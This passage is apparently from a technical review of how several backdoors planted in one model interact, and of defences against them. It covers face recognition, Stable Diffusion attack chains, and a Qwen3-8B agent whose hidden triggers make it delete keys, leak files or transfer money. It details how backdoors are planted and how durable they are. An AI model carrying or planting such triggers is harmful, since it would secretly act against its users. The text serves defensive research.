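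The results depend more on the targets. The main experiments used class 8 as the mark's target. When the researchers tried classes 1 to 9 on CIFAR-10, with the attacker targeting class 0, class 8 had the lowest false positive rate, at 4%. Two other classes had rates of 13.6% and 17.8%, so the limit of 10.5% partly reflects a favourable choice of target. The researchers did not try class 0, where the mark and the attacker's backdoor would share a target and should not collide.

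Detection was also weaker when attackers made up 70% of the clients and used different triggers and targets. The server caught 86.2% of malicious updates, and the attackers' ASR in the shared model reached 24.7%. The 86.2% figure, from a table by Li, Gu and colleagues, is inconsistent with their statement that the true positive rate stayed above 99% in their tests with several attackers.

### Weight edits that leave each other intact

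A second backdoor can leave the first intact, even when neither attacker knows about the other. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, planted several backdoors in one face-recognition network by changing its last layer directly, without training.

The network, an implementation of FaceNet, converts each photograph into a vector of 512 numbers rather than choosing from a fixed list of people. It reports that two photographs show the same person if the angle between their vectors is small enough. The backdoors are triggered by particular people's faces, so they need no added pattern. One type makes the network treat two photographs of a chosen person as showing different people, which would hide that person from a camera system. The other makes it treat two chosen people as the same person, which would let one of them use the other's passport.

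Zehavi and colleagues first tested each backdoor in a separate model. They then put ten backdoors of the first type into one model, one at a time, and four of the second type into another. They made each new edit as if the model were clean. They measured every backdoor after the last edit and repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

| Backdoors | ASR alone | ASR together | Largest loss | Accuracy on other people |
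|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people made unrecognisable | 97.02–98.31% | 96.39–97.81% | 1.01 points | 98.87% |
| Four pairs of people confused | 98.14–98.47% | 97.91–99.07% | 0.56 points | 98.98% |

The attack success rate (ASR) of the ten backdoors fell by 0.53 percentage points on average, and even the one with the largest loss had a retention of 0.99. Among the four pairs, one backdoor's ASR rose by 0.93 points. The clean model's accuracy on other people was 99.35%, so ten backdoors lowered that accuracy by about half a percentage point.

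The geometry of spaces with many dimensions explains why the edits interfere so little. Two vectors of length 1 overlap completely if they point the same way, giving a product of 1, and not at all if they are perpendicular, giving 0. For two random directions u and v in a space of d dimensions, the average of the squared overlap is

average of (u · v)² = 1/d

because the squared components of v add up to 1 and no direction is favoured over the others. The typical overlap is therefore about 1/√d. In three dimensions this is 0.58, so random directions often overlap a good deal. In 512 dimensions it is only 0.04, which means that two random directions are nearly always almost perpendicular.

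Each edit makes the network discard one direction in this space, which greatly changes how it treats the targeted people. A typical unrelated face has only about 1/512 (0.2%) of its squared length along that direction, and ten edits together remove about 2%. The angles between other people's photographs therefore hardly change, and the network still recognises them. The directions that the other backdoors depend on also remain almost unchanged.

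The directions that represent real faces are not random, and those of people the network represents similarly will overlap more. Zehavi and colleagues also point out that discarding several directions affects anyone whose vector lies close to a combination of them. Accuracy should therefore decline gradually as backdoors are added, starting long before the network runs out of dimensions.

In both the shared-region calculation and this geometry, interference grows with the overlap between the backdoors. Triggers that land in the same region overlap heavily and affect each other, while nearly perpendicular edits do not. The two sets of experiments also differ in other ways. The face-recognition backdoors use real faces, which the network has already learned to keep apart, and the network has no fixed classes for them to compete over. Each edit also changes the model in one calculated step,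 whereas training can disturb many weights unrelated to the new backdoor. Zehavi and colleagues expect backdoors planted by successive rounds of training to be forgotten quickly, but they did not test this on their own network.

The edits' resistance to one another is also little evidence of how well they would withstand training. All of them are in the last layer, which developers often retrain when they adapt a face-recognition model. Direct editing doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will last in other kinds of model either, since an edited backdoor in a text-to-image model did not survive when other attacks followed it.

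## Six attack methods applied in turn to one text-to-image model

People who modify a released checkpoint one after another may use different techniques, such as editing a few matrices directly or training on poisoned pictures. Wang and colleagues simulated this by applying six attack methods in turn to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely reused image generator, and testing how well the first method's backdoors still worked. The six included their own method, Hydra, designed to keep many backdoors working in one model. Hydra's backdoors still succeeded 89% of the time after the other five attacks, while those of most other methods clearly weakened. But the experiment was small, and at least one of the rival methods may never have worked.

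### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each of several dozen steps. A text encoder first converts the prompt into vectors, roughly one per word. A network called the U-Net then removes the noise from a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder expands the result to full size.

The prompt influences the picture through cross-attention layers inside the U-Net. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the matrices involved. Write x for the U-Net's current description of one region of the picture and cᵢ for the vector of word i. The layer computes

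q = W_q x, kᵢ = W_k cᵢ, vᵢ = W_v cᵢ

and adds to the region a weighted sum of the vᵢ, in which the weight of word i is proportional to exp(q · kᵢ / √d), where d is the length of the vectors. The better a word's kᵢ matches the region's q, the more that word influences the region, and vᵢ is what it contributes. In a prompt for a photo of a bird, the word "bird" gets the most weight where the bird will appear.

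An attacker can make the encoder produce the wrong vectors for a triggered prompt, make the matrices turn the right vectors into the wrong content, or make the rest of the U-Net draw the wrong thing. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, each backdoor ties a trigger and a source concept to a target concept. For example, a prompt for sunglasses produces an image of a sandwich if it contains the trigger and of sunglasses otherwise.

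The table shows what each method changes. It also gives the results of a preliminary test in which eight attackers in a row all used the same method, with 50 concept pairs divided among them. People judged the pictures.

| Method | What it changes | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra | Text encoder and U-Net | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| Nightshade | U-Net, through poisoned training pictures | 81.8% | 83.2% |
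| EvilEdit | Matrices in the cross-attention layers | 78.3% | 60.1% |
| Rickroll | Text encoder | 74.2% | 91.3% |
| BAGM | Text encoder or U-Net, depending on the variant | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| Villan | The model's weights, through a LoRA correction | 0.0% | 35.8% |

Rickroll comes from *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022), Villan from *VillanDiffusion* (2023) and Nightshade from *Nightshade* (2023). Nightshade was designed to discourage companies from training on artists' work without permission. The original version has no separate trigger, because the name of the poisoned concept activates it.

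### The mixed chains

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues divided 50 concept pairs among the six methods, so that each had eight or nine. Each method went first in three chains, with the other five following in a different order each time, which gave 18 of the 720 possible chains. After each stage, they measured the attack success rate of the first method's backdoors and the model's accuracy on the same concepts without the trigger.

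They also took one fixed order of the other five methods and inserted Hydra at different places in it.

| Hydra's place | Methods that followed | ASR, judged by people | ASR, scored automatically | Clean accuracy, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | – | 98.8% | 96.2% | 98.3% |
| First | Rickroll, Villan, EvilEdit, BAGM, Nightshade | 89.2% | 85.1% | 91.3% |
| Fourth | BAGM, Nightshade | 93.4% | 91.1% | 96.3% |
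| Last | – | 97.9% | 95.4% | 97.6% |

Retention was 0.90 when five methods followed Hydra and 0.95 when two did. The result when Hydra was applied last shows that it can plant its backdoors in a model that five other attackers have already altered, but does not measure survival, since no attack followed.

The figures for Hydra alone match those from the test with eight successive Hydra attackers, so they probably come from that model rather than one with a single set of eight or nine backdoors. This makes them an imperfect baseline, but using the result for Hydra applied last instead hardly changes the retention.

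Hydra's loss in first place is probably real, but the difference between first and fourth place may be chance. The researchers had people judge 100 pictures per model, with one person looking at each. For a success rate p measured on n pictures, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which comes to 3.1 percentage points at 89.2% and 2.5 points at 93.4%. The two rates differ by 4.2 points, and the standard error of that difference is 4.0 points. The gap between first and last place is 8.7 points, about two and a half times its standard error.

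This calculation is only a rough guide. Wang and colleagues averaged their results over an unstated number of runs, which would reduce the error. But pictures of the same concept pair tend to succeed or fail together, and Hydra had very few pairs. If one pair stopped working completely, the ASR would fall by 11 to 13 points, more than Hydra's entire loss in first position. So at 89.2%, all of Hydra's backdoors could have weakened slightly, or one could have nearly disappeared.

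The automatic scores are in the same order. They come from CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a text. A picture counts as correct if its rating exceeds a threshold, which Wang and colleagues set at the 25th percentile of ratings for clean pictures. A quarter of clean pictures should therefore fail, but 95.9% of the unmodified model's pictures pass. The threshold must have come from a different set of pictures, so the automatic scores are more useful for comparing models than as success rates.

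Moving Hydra from fourth place to first also changed which methods came after it, adding Rickroll, Villan and EvilEdit. Any extra loss could come from the greater number of later attacks or from one of these three. Rickroll is an obvious candidate because it retrains the text encoder, which Hydra also uses. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to keep the number of later attacks fixed and vary the methods. With Hydra first, they tried only three of the 120 possible orders of the other five methods, so a more damaging order may exist.

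### How the other methods fared

Wang and colleagues plot the results for the other methods and describe them without giving numbers. ASR often fell clearly for BAGM, EvilEdit, Rickroll and Villan as more attacks followed. Hydra's ASR varied only slightly with the order of attacks. For Nightshade, the researchers mention unstable clean accuracy under some orders but no clear drop in ASR, so its backdoors may have lasted fairly well too.

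EvilEdit's losses show that later changes can weaken a backdoor planted by direct editing, whereas the face-recognition edits left one another intact. One possible reason is that the parts of an image generator work in sequence. EvilEdit changes the cross-attention matrices to fit the vectors that the text encoder produces at the time of the edit. If a later attacker retrains the encoder, the same triggered prompt produces different vectors, which the edit may no longer fit. The chains of attacks combine too many changes to test this explanation.

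The comparison also depends on how well each method worked at the start, which varies greatly with the set-up. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested several of the same methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with only one backdoor, which made the model draw a cat when the prompt asked for a dog. Rickroll succeeded 95% to 97% of the time, depending on the automatic judge, and EvilEdit 37% to 61%. In Wang and colleagues' preliminary test, EvilEdit did slightly better than Rickroll. EvilEdit also did much more damage in that test, lowering clean accuracy to 60.1%, whereas in *BackdoorDM* the model with one EvilEdit backdoor drew ordinary prompts about as well as most of the other backdoored models did.

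Villan is the most doubtful case. It lets the attacker choose a picture for the model to produce, and Lin and colleagues found that it reproduced such a picture almost exactly. Wang and colleagues tested whether it could replace one concept with another, and people judged it successful 0% of the time at every number of concept pairs. Each 0% is an average that includes the last of the eight attackers, whose backdoors nobody had overwritten, so Villan apparently failed to plant them. Yet the researchers list Villan among the methods with clear drops, which would require a starting ASR above 0%. It may have worked better as the first attack on a clean model, but the drop is impossible to interpret without that starting ASR.

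In an appendix, Wang and colleagues tracked the first backdoor as a control while adding new ones with the same method. Both its ASR and the model's clean accuracy fell gradually, so later attacks can do harm even when they don't mix methods. In the preliminary test of Hydra with 50 concept pairs, the average ASR over eight attackers was 98.8%, which means that no attacker's ASR could be lower than 90.4%, even if the other seven were at 100%. Allowing for sampling error, the first Hydra attacker's backdoors therefore survived seven more rounds of Hydra at least about as well as they survived the five different methods.

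The mixed chains have no control with equally long clean training. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakens Hydra, so it is unclear how much of the 9.6-point loss is due to overwriting.

The test may also have been fairly mild. EvilEdit and Villan badly damaged the model when eight attackers in a row used them, but after a chain that included both, the model still drew Hydra's source concepts correctly 91.3% of the time. Either a single attack by each method does much less harm, or the harm mostly affects the concepts that each method targets. Wang and colleagues also chose and adapted the rival methods themselves, then compared them with their own method, which they had designed for models with several attackers. The designers of the rival methods mostly assumed a single attacker. The results are good evidence that Hydra can survive several later attacks, but weaker evidence of how much better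 it is than the alternatives.

### Conflicting associations

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to conflicting associations between text and images. If one attacker's data link a concept to one kind of picture and another's link the same or a related concept to a different kind, training produces a compromise in the shared weights. The vectors for the two concepts drift from their original meanings, and several words may start to compete for the same region of the picture. Enough of these conflicts can ruin the model's ordinary pictures as well as its backdoors.

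The idea builds on *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, in which Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training data contain many false captions. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 captioned pictures. For each concept they poisoned, 40 of the pictures had captions naming that concept but showed something else.

| Poisoned concepts | Share of training data poisoned | Accuracy on poisoned concepts | Accuracy on other concepts |
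|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 90% |
| 100 | 8% | 64% | 66% |
| 250 | 20% | 43% | 44% |
| 500 | 40% | 37% | 34% |

The model became as bad at drawing unpoisoned concepts as poisoned ones, which Ding and colleagues call implosion. When they mapped which parts of a picture the cross-attention layers connected to each word, the maps showed only scattered noise. By contrast, a model with one poisoned concept, which had learned to draw a chandelier for "bird", produced a clear map of a chandelier.

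To explain the difference, Ding and colleagues define a measure of how hard a set of captioned pictures is to learn:

difficulty = α F + (1 − α) S

F is the average mismatch between a picture and its own caption. S measures how much the similarities among the pictures differ from those among their captions. The researchers set α to 0.8. On their data, the difficulty rose from 0.441 with no poisoning to 0.444 with one poisoned concept and 0.592 with 500. They argue that a model can learn a single false link precisely, but that with hundreds of them it learns only a blurred average of all its training data.

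The damage was also hard to undo. In a version of the attack with subtler poisoned pictures, fine-tuning on 30,000 clean pictures raised accuracy from 57% to 73%, well short of the original 90%.

It is uncertain how far this explains the mixed chains. Ding and colleagues say their formula applies when someone fine-tunes a clean model on poisoned data. They leave already poisoned models to future work, and every stage of a chain after the first starts from such a model. Their poisoned captions also contradict a word's ordinary meaning, whereas a backdoor's trigger lets the model tell the two meanings apart. The chains involved only 50 concept pairs in all, half the smallest number in the table, and no two attackers shared a pair. Direct conflicts over one concept were therefore probably rare, and interference would have had to come mostly from overlap between related concepts or triggers.

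*Nightshade* provides good evidence that this kind of overlap matters. It poisoned one concept at a time in a newer model, Stable Diffusion XL, and checked 2,000 concepts for side effects. With 100 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on the target concept and 76% on its closest neighbours, such as "puppy" when the target was "dog". The rate fell to 22% for more distant concepts and 5% for the most distant group, which is no more than the error rate of a clean model. That last group contained 1,929 of the 2,000 concepts, so two concepts picked at random will seldom interfere directly.

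The same researchers poisoned one model to produce cats when asked for dogs and impressionism when asked for fantasy art. A prompt that mentioned both dogs and fantasy art produced an impressionist cat. When they poisoned 250 concepts, the model's pictures became poor for all kinds of prompts, evidently because side effects too small to notice between any two unrelated concepts had accumulated.

Training W_v on one prompt hardly changes its output for another whose vector is nearly perpendicular, so well-separated associations should interfere less, as in the last layer of a classifier. Hydra therefore makes its triggered prompts distinct from one another and from ordinary prompts. When Wang and colleagues removed the features meant to keep them distinct, Hydra's ASR fell from 98.8% to 76.1%, about the level of the rival methods, and its clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 74.0%.

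That comparison shows that separation helps in planting many backdoors, but not that it made them last, because the researchers did not run the weaker version through the mixed chains. They also don't report how close Hydra's triggered prompts were to those of the other methods, or whether the closest ones did the most harm. Hydra also trains more of the model than most of the other methods, which could account for some of its advantage.

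The choice of model may matter as well. Ding and colleagues found that poisoning 100 concepts lowered the share of pictures that were both accurate and of good visual quality from 88% to 58% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 88% to 50% in Stable Diffusion XL and from 89% to 18% in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Hydra also worked on Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5, with ASRs of 96.6% and 94.7%, but Wang and colleagues ran the mixed chains only on version 1.5, the model least affected by poisoning in Ding and colleagues' comparison.

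### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Most people who adapt an image generator are not attackers, so Wang and colleagues also tested ordinary full fine-tuning and LoRA fine-tuning separately on a model containing Hydra backdoors. In both cases, the backdoors faded gradually while clean accuracy stayed fairly stable. LoRA weakened them less, particularly in the later stages of training.

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, examine the same pattern in language models. Many researchers blame the low rank of LoRA's correction, but Luong and Chen argue that its small size and poor direction matter more. In their simplified model, a linear classifier has weights W, and fine-tuning adds s ΔW, where ΔW is the learned correction and s its scale. The classifier is certain to prefer the correct label on a triggered input once

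s > (ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)) × (σ_W / σ_Δ)

provided that ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr. Here σ_W and σ_Δ are the most that W and ΔW can stretch any input, and ρ_bd is the strength of the backdoor's pull towards its target. The correction's push towards the right label on clean inputs is ρ_cl, and ρ_tr is the most that adding the trigger can disturb that push. Suppose σ_W is 20 times σ_Δ, ρ_bd is 0.5 and ρ_cl exceeds ρ_tr by 0.25. The scale would then have to be above 40.

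In every layer Luong and Chen examined, σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_W. They suggest that LoRA often has little to learn because the model can already do most of the new task. One backdoored model scored 86% on its new task before any fine-tuning. LoRA may also have little to learn when a user wants only a slight change of style from an image generator, though the formula does not cover image generators.

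*When LoRA Betrays* (2026) offers an explanation specific to image generators. Low-rank corrections tend to make smooth, broad changes and produce sharp exceptions poorly, such as drawing a cat for one phrase and a car for another that means nearly the same. A backdoor is a sharp exception, so a LoRA correction that changes the overall style could leave it in place. The paper applies this argument to planting backdoors, not removing them. If it is right, it may also help explain why Villan, which trains through LoRA, performed so badly when it had to learn several conflicting pairs.

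Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of fine-tuning by number of training steps. They did not check whether the models had changed equally or learned the new material equally well, so LoRA may have removed less of the backdoors partly because it changed the model less overall. The reason matters little to someone who downloads the result. Adapters slightly outnumber fine-tuned models in Wei and colleagues' count of public checkpoints, so the method that removes less of a backdoor is at least as common as the other.

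## A second backdoor installed over an unknown one in a language model agent

Developers, as well as attackers, may add a second backdoor. A developer who suspects that a downloaded model has a backdoor, but doesn't know its trigger, cannot train the backdoor away directly. The developer can instead plant a known backdoor on top of the unknown one, a step called defensive poisoning, and then train the known one away in the hope of removing both.

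Huang and colleagues tested this defence on a language model agent. When the defensive backdoor took hold, it erased the original backdoor in 56% of cases, and they report that training the defensive backdoor away also removed almost all of the original backdoors that remained. However, these counts depend on how they classify the outcomes, and the agent sometimes still recognised a trigger after it had stopped carrying out the associated action.

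### The agent and its backdoors

All the experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, as an agent in the simulated environment of *AgentDyn* (2026). The agent uses tools to carry out a user's tasks. The environment also includes malicious tasks, which researchers normally use to test whether text planted in an agent's inputs can hijack it. Huang and colleagues used these tasks as the actions the backdoors were meant to trigger. The environment checks whether an action really happened, for example whether a file has been deleted.

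The researchers used nine triggers: three based on the user's location, one on the range of internet addresses the user connects from, four on the language of the request and one on a formal writing style. Any trigger could be paired with any of seven actions by the agent: deleting a folder of login keys, sending a file to an outsider, creating a calendar event, deleting a file from a shared drive, emailing someone outside the company, changing a password or transferring money.

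In the poisoned training examples, which a "teacher" model helped produce, the agent writes a set phrase announcing that it has detected a trigger, carries out the malicious action, and then returns to the user's task. All triggers in a family share the same phrase. The researchers can therefore measure recognition separately, as the share of triggered inputs on which the agent writes the phrase.

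On their own, the fourteen backdoors that the researchers planted through full fine-tuning had an ASR of 90% to 100% and never activated without the trigger. The unmodified model completes 50% to 69% of ordinary tasks, depending on the kind of task. Most of the backdoored models did about as well, but two completed only 23%.

In the main experiment, the researchers tested 115 pairs of backdoors. For each pair, they installed an original backdoor and then a defensive one with a different trigger and a different action. A real defender would choose a harmless action for the defensive backdoor, but the researchers took both actions from the same list of malicious actions. The results therefore apply equally to a second attacker who knows nothing about the first.

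### What the defensive backdoor did to the original

| Outcome for the original backdoor | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted | 19 |
| Persisted | 15 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Not counted, because the defensive backdoor failed to install | 15 |

The defensive backdoor was successfully installed in 100 pairs, so the first four figures are both counts and percentages. The original backdoor was erased in 56% of those pairs, or 49% of all 115 attempts. With 100 pairs, the 56% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and the real uncertainty is greater because the same backdoored models appear in several pairs.

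Huang and colleagues give two rules for sorting the outcomes and contradict themselves about which one they used. In the main text, they say all their result figures use a rule based on which action each trigger sets off. Under that rule, a backdoor counts as rerouted only if the old trigger produces the newer action more than 15% of the time. In the appendix on the 115 pairs, they say they used success and recognition rates instead. Under that rule, a backdoor counts as rerouted if the agent still announces the old trigger at least half the time but carries out the original action no more than 5% of the time, whatever it does instead.

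The counts must come from the appendix rule, because the main-text rule would have excluded at least five of the 19 rerouted pairs, in which the old trigger never or almost never produced the newer action. The old trigger produced the newer action at least half the time in only eight of the 19. The other 11 include agents that announced the trigger and then did nothing malicious, which is much better for the user.

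The choice of rule affects the other counts too. Some of the ten partial survivors would probably count as persistent under the main-text rule, whose threshold is an attack success rate of 15% instead of 50%. Some of the 56 erased backdoors are what the researchers call covert reroutes, where the agent no longer announces the old trigger but still responds to it with the newer action.

The experiment has no control trained on clean data for the same length of time, so some of the 56 erased backdoors might have faded under any further training, not because of the second backdoor. This doubt does not apply to the pairs in which the old trigger produced the newer action, because clean data could not have taught the agent that action.

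Survival also depended on how the original backdoor was taught. Huang and colleagues took five original backdoors that had survived especially well, with attack success rates of 54% to 77% after the defensive backdoor was installed, and planted them again using examples from a different teacher model. The new versions worked just as reliably at first, but the defensive backdoor erased four of the five. They conclude that durability depends on the form of the teacher's examples, not on whether the model has learned the link between trigger and action.

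This is weak evidence, because the five were chosen for their unusual survival and the test was not repeated with the original teacher. If survival were pure luck, with a 56% chance of erasure each time, at least four of five new attempts would end in erasure about 27% of the time.

### How an old trigger comes to set off the newer action

In one rerouted pair, the original backdoor made the agent send a file to an outsider when the user wrote in Chinese, and the defensive backdoor made it transfer money when the user wrote in Japanese.

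1. After the original training, a request in Chinese led the agent to announce a language trigger and send the file. It did so in all 26 tests.
2. The defensive training taught the agent to announce a language trigger when the request was in Japanese, using the same phrase, and then to transfer money.
3. When the user wrote in Chinese again, the agent still announced a language trigger, but it had now learned to follow that phrase with a money transfer. In a full takeover, it transfers the money and no longer sends the file.

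Because the agent announces a trigger before acting on it, the success rate of the original backdoor is the product of two probabilities:

P(old action | old trigger) = P(phrase | old trigger) × P(old action | phrase and old trigger)

Defensive training with the same phrase can leave the first probability high while pushing the second towards zero. If the two backdoors use different phrases, the new examples don't directly change what follows the old phrase.

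This would explain the clearest pattern in the results. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages or two locations, the original backdoor never persisted. It was always erased or rerouted. Persistence occurred only when the types differed. Takeovers were also more common among rerouted pairs of the same type:

| Rerouted pairs | Number | Average rate at which the old trigger produced the newer action | Pairs where it did so at least half the time |
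|---|---|---|---|
| Same trigger type | 10 | 58% | 6 |
| Different trigger types | 9 | 23% | 2 |

The numbers are small enough that a split at least as uneven as six against two would occur about one time in nine even if trigger type made no difference. The absence of persistence could also be partly luck, since at an overall persistence rate of 15%, a group of 20 pairs would contain no persistent backdoor about 4% of the time.

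Because of the shared phrase, the pattern may not hold for real attacks. Huang and colleagues put the phrase in the training examples so that they could measure recognition, but a real attacker has no reason to make the agent announce the trigger. Without a common phrase, two languages might still rely on enough of the same parts of the model to interfere with each other, but the experiment did not test this. A defender who doesn't know the original trigger also cannot deliberately choose one of the same type.

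An exploratory comparison of the weights gives some support to the idea that the two backdoors share machinery. For eight pairs, the researchers listed the 50,000 weights that each backdoor's training had changed most and found that between 0.2% and 9.4% were on both lists. Two random lists from a model of this size would share less than 0.001%. But the overlap did not predict what happened to the original backdoor. The two pairs in which it was rerouted had the smallest and largest overlaps, and the pairs in which it was erased or persisted fell between them.

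### Training the defensive backdoor away

In the last step, the defender trains the agent on examples that pair the defensive trigger with harmless behaviour. Huang and colleagues tried one version in which the agent ignores the trigger and does the user's task, and another in which it reports the trigger, declines the malicious action and then does the task.

In the 40 reported runs of this step, the defensive backdoor stopped working completely in 37 and kept an ASR of only 1% to 2% in the other three. The original backdoor's ASR was below 5% afterward in 21 of the 22 runs that taught the agent to ignore the trigger, and in 14 of the 18 that taught it to decline. Teaching the agent to ignore the trigger may work better, but a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in nine. It lowered the agent's success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

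These figures probably overstate how well the step works. The researchers say that the runs over-represent original backdoors that had not persisted through the defensive poisoning, so some needed little or no further removal. They again ran no control with clean training, which might have removed some of the surviving backdoors without any defensive backdoor. They also did not check whether further training could bring the original action back, so some backdoors they count as erased may be dormant.

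### Recognition after the action has gone

The agents that learned to decline show that an agent can recognize a trigger without acting on it. In all three models for which the researchers highlight this result, the agent announced the defensive trigger every time and never carried out its action. Because the training taught exactly this behavior, the result doesn't show that recognition and action separate without such training. The rerouted pairs are better evidence of that. In those pairs, the agent usually still announced the original trigger after training that never mentioned it, even though the original action had almost disappeared.

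Huang and colleagues also looked for traces of recognition inside one model after both steps of the defence. They used the Jacobian lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that translates a model's internal state into words the model is inclined to produce. A language model processes each word through a series of layers, and each layer outputs a vector h. The lens estimates how a small change in h at one layer would affect the vector at the final layer:

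J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

The average covers many prompts and text positions. Multiplying a layer's vector by J estimates its contribution to the final layer, and the model's output matrix then turns that estimate into a score for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary.

The original backdoor in this example made the agent transfer money when the user connected from a certain range of internet addresses. Before the defence, words related to the trigger dominated the last third of the layers on a triggered input. After the defence, the agent responded normally to the same input and ordinary words dominated the final layers, but some trigger-related words still ranked in the top ten in the preceding layers. The researchers interpret these words as traces of trigger awareness.

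Before the defence, trigger-related words were also prominent when the address was ordinary, and other words replaced them only at the final layer. The presence of trigger-related words therefore doesn't show that the model has recognised a trigger. Showing that would require comparing triggered and ordinary inputs in the model after the defence, but the researchers present only the triggered one.

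The lens may also be biased towards these words, because Huang and colleagues averaged across only 64 to 160 examples from the backdoor and clean-up training, in which the announcements are common. The lens's inventors averaged across 1,000 general prompts to separate what a model is generally inclined to say from what it says in one context.

### Backdoors installed together

An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. Huang and colleagues trained models with two, three or four backdoors and then added a new, unrelated one. The new backdoor erased the existing ones in 28 of 78 cases (36%), compared with 56% when the model had only one existing backdoor. Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or partly preserved, and few kept working at full strength.

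The 20-point difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, though this ratio overstates the certainty because backdoors in the same model are not independent. Huang and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted together reinforce one another. But they did not test the same backdoors both alone and together under the same later training, so differences between the two sets of backdoors could explain part of the gap.

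Training away the new backdoor still removed most of the original ones, whose attack success rate was below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. The researchers also tested a defender who knows one of the original triggers. They took each model with several backdoors, trained away one backdoor at a time, and measured the others.

| Backdoors in the model | Models | Tests of the other backdoors | ASR below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
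| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 3 | 36 | 30 |
| All | 9 | 60 | 52 |

The known backdoor always disappeared, and so did 87% of the others. Removing a backdoor triggered by a location, a language or formal writing nearly always removed the others, but removing one triggered by internet addresses often did not. In one such case, another backdoor that transferred money in response to French still worked every time.

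In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) ran the clean-training control that these experiments lack. They studied up to eight backdoors at a time in six language models of one to eight billion parameters. The backdoors made a model switch to French or German, adopt a positive or negative tone, write in capitals or lower case, or produce one of two fixed sentences. The researchers trained away one backdoor at a time and compared the result with that of equally long training on text without triggers.

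In Llama 3.1 8B, the backdoors still worked after the clean training, but removing one backdoor often removed others. For example, training away the German backdoor also removed the French one. The fixed-sentence backdoors, however, almost always kept working when the researchers removed a backdoor of another kind.

To explain which backdoors fall together, Bouger and colleagues compared the internal changes that different removals cause. For prompts containing a given trigger, let s_i(c) be the amount by which removal i changes the activity of component c. The distance between two removals is then

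distance(i, j) = sum over all components c of |s_i(c) − s_j(c)|

A backdoor usually stopped working when removing a different backdoor changed the model in a way close enough to what removing the first one would have done. In Llama 3.1 8B, the distance between the two sets of changes had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the first backdoor's remaining attack success rate (ASR), where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together.

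The correlation doesn't prove that similar changes cause the backdoors to disappear together. A model that has stopped responding to a trigger will naturally resemble one trained to ignore it. The measure also compares only the size of the changes, so two removals could change a component in opposite directions and still score as similar.

The similarity of the triggers may also explain some of the effect. In the main experiments, every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore such sequences in general. When the researchers gave one backdoor a very different kind of trigger, removing the French backdoor had little effect on it, but removing the backdoor with the different trigger noticeably weakened the French one.

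### Related defences

The defence in *Backdoor Collapse* deliberately uses rerouting. The defender installs two backdoors that produce the same harmless phrase, so unknown triggers tend to produce it too once these backdoors override the unknown ones. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when the two known triggers appear, which should also restore normal answers to the unknown triggers.

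The researchers tested the defence on models fine-tuned to add a word to the start of their answers in response to a trigger. The table shows averages over word, phrase and paragraph triggers.

| Model | ASR before | After clean fine-tuning | After the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 41% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 90% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 90% | 4% |

The average attack success rate (ASR) after the defence was 4.41%. Clean fine-tuning lowered the ASR much less in all three models, so further training alone does not explain the result. The alternative defence that worked best on average mixed in weights from a clean model before fine-tuning, and it left ASRs of 9% to 27%. Accuracy on the models' ordinary task, judging whether film reviews are positive, hardly changed.

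The defence worked less well when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of particular words. In a test on harmful requests with Llama 3 8B, the attack still succeeded 23% of the time. The defender's own triggers probably resembled an inserted word or phrase more than a sentence structure.

*P2P* (2025) proposes keeping the known backdoor in use. The defender trains the model to give specially chosen labels whenever a harmless trigger is present, then adds that trigger to the model's inputs during use. This restricts the model's answers to those labels, which is meant to stop an unknown trigger from producing the attacker's answer.

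In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) address an earlier stage, when the defender is about to train a model on data that may contain poisoned examples. The defender adds four triggers to the data, each paired with a string of random words, so the model learns the attacker's backdoor and the defensive ones in the same run. The defender then briefly trains the model on 128 clean examples, with and without the defensive triggers, which teaches it to answer normally.

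The attacker had poisoned 20% of the data to make the model either insult users or refuse their requests. Across four kinds of trigger and two models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, the attacks succeeded 36% to 96% of the time without the defence and less than 4% of the time with it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 128 examples removed some backdoors, but others still worked up to 95% of the time. The defence also made Qwen3 8B somewhat worse at following ordinary instructions, which it did correctly 77% to 89% of the time, compared with 90% for a model trained on clean data.

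Kim and Lee argue that the defence works by merging the attacker's backdoor with the defensive ones. Before the second round of training, they found cross-activation in both directions. The defensive triggers sometimes produced refusals, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the random words. They also measured how each trigger shifts the model's internal vector for a prompt. With Δ_def for the shift caused by a defensive trigger, and P for the projection onto the two main directions in which the attacker's trigger shifts prompts, the overlap is

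r = |P Δ_def|² / |Δ_def|²

It averaged 0.30 for the insult backdoors and 0.38 for the refusal backdoors, compared with 0.001 or less for random directions.

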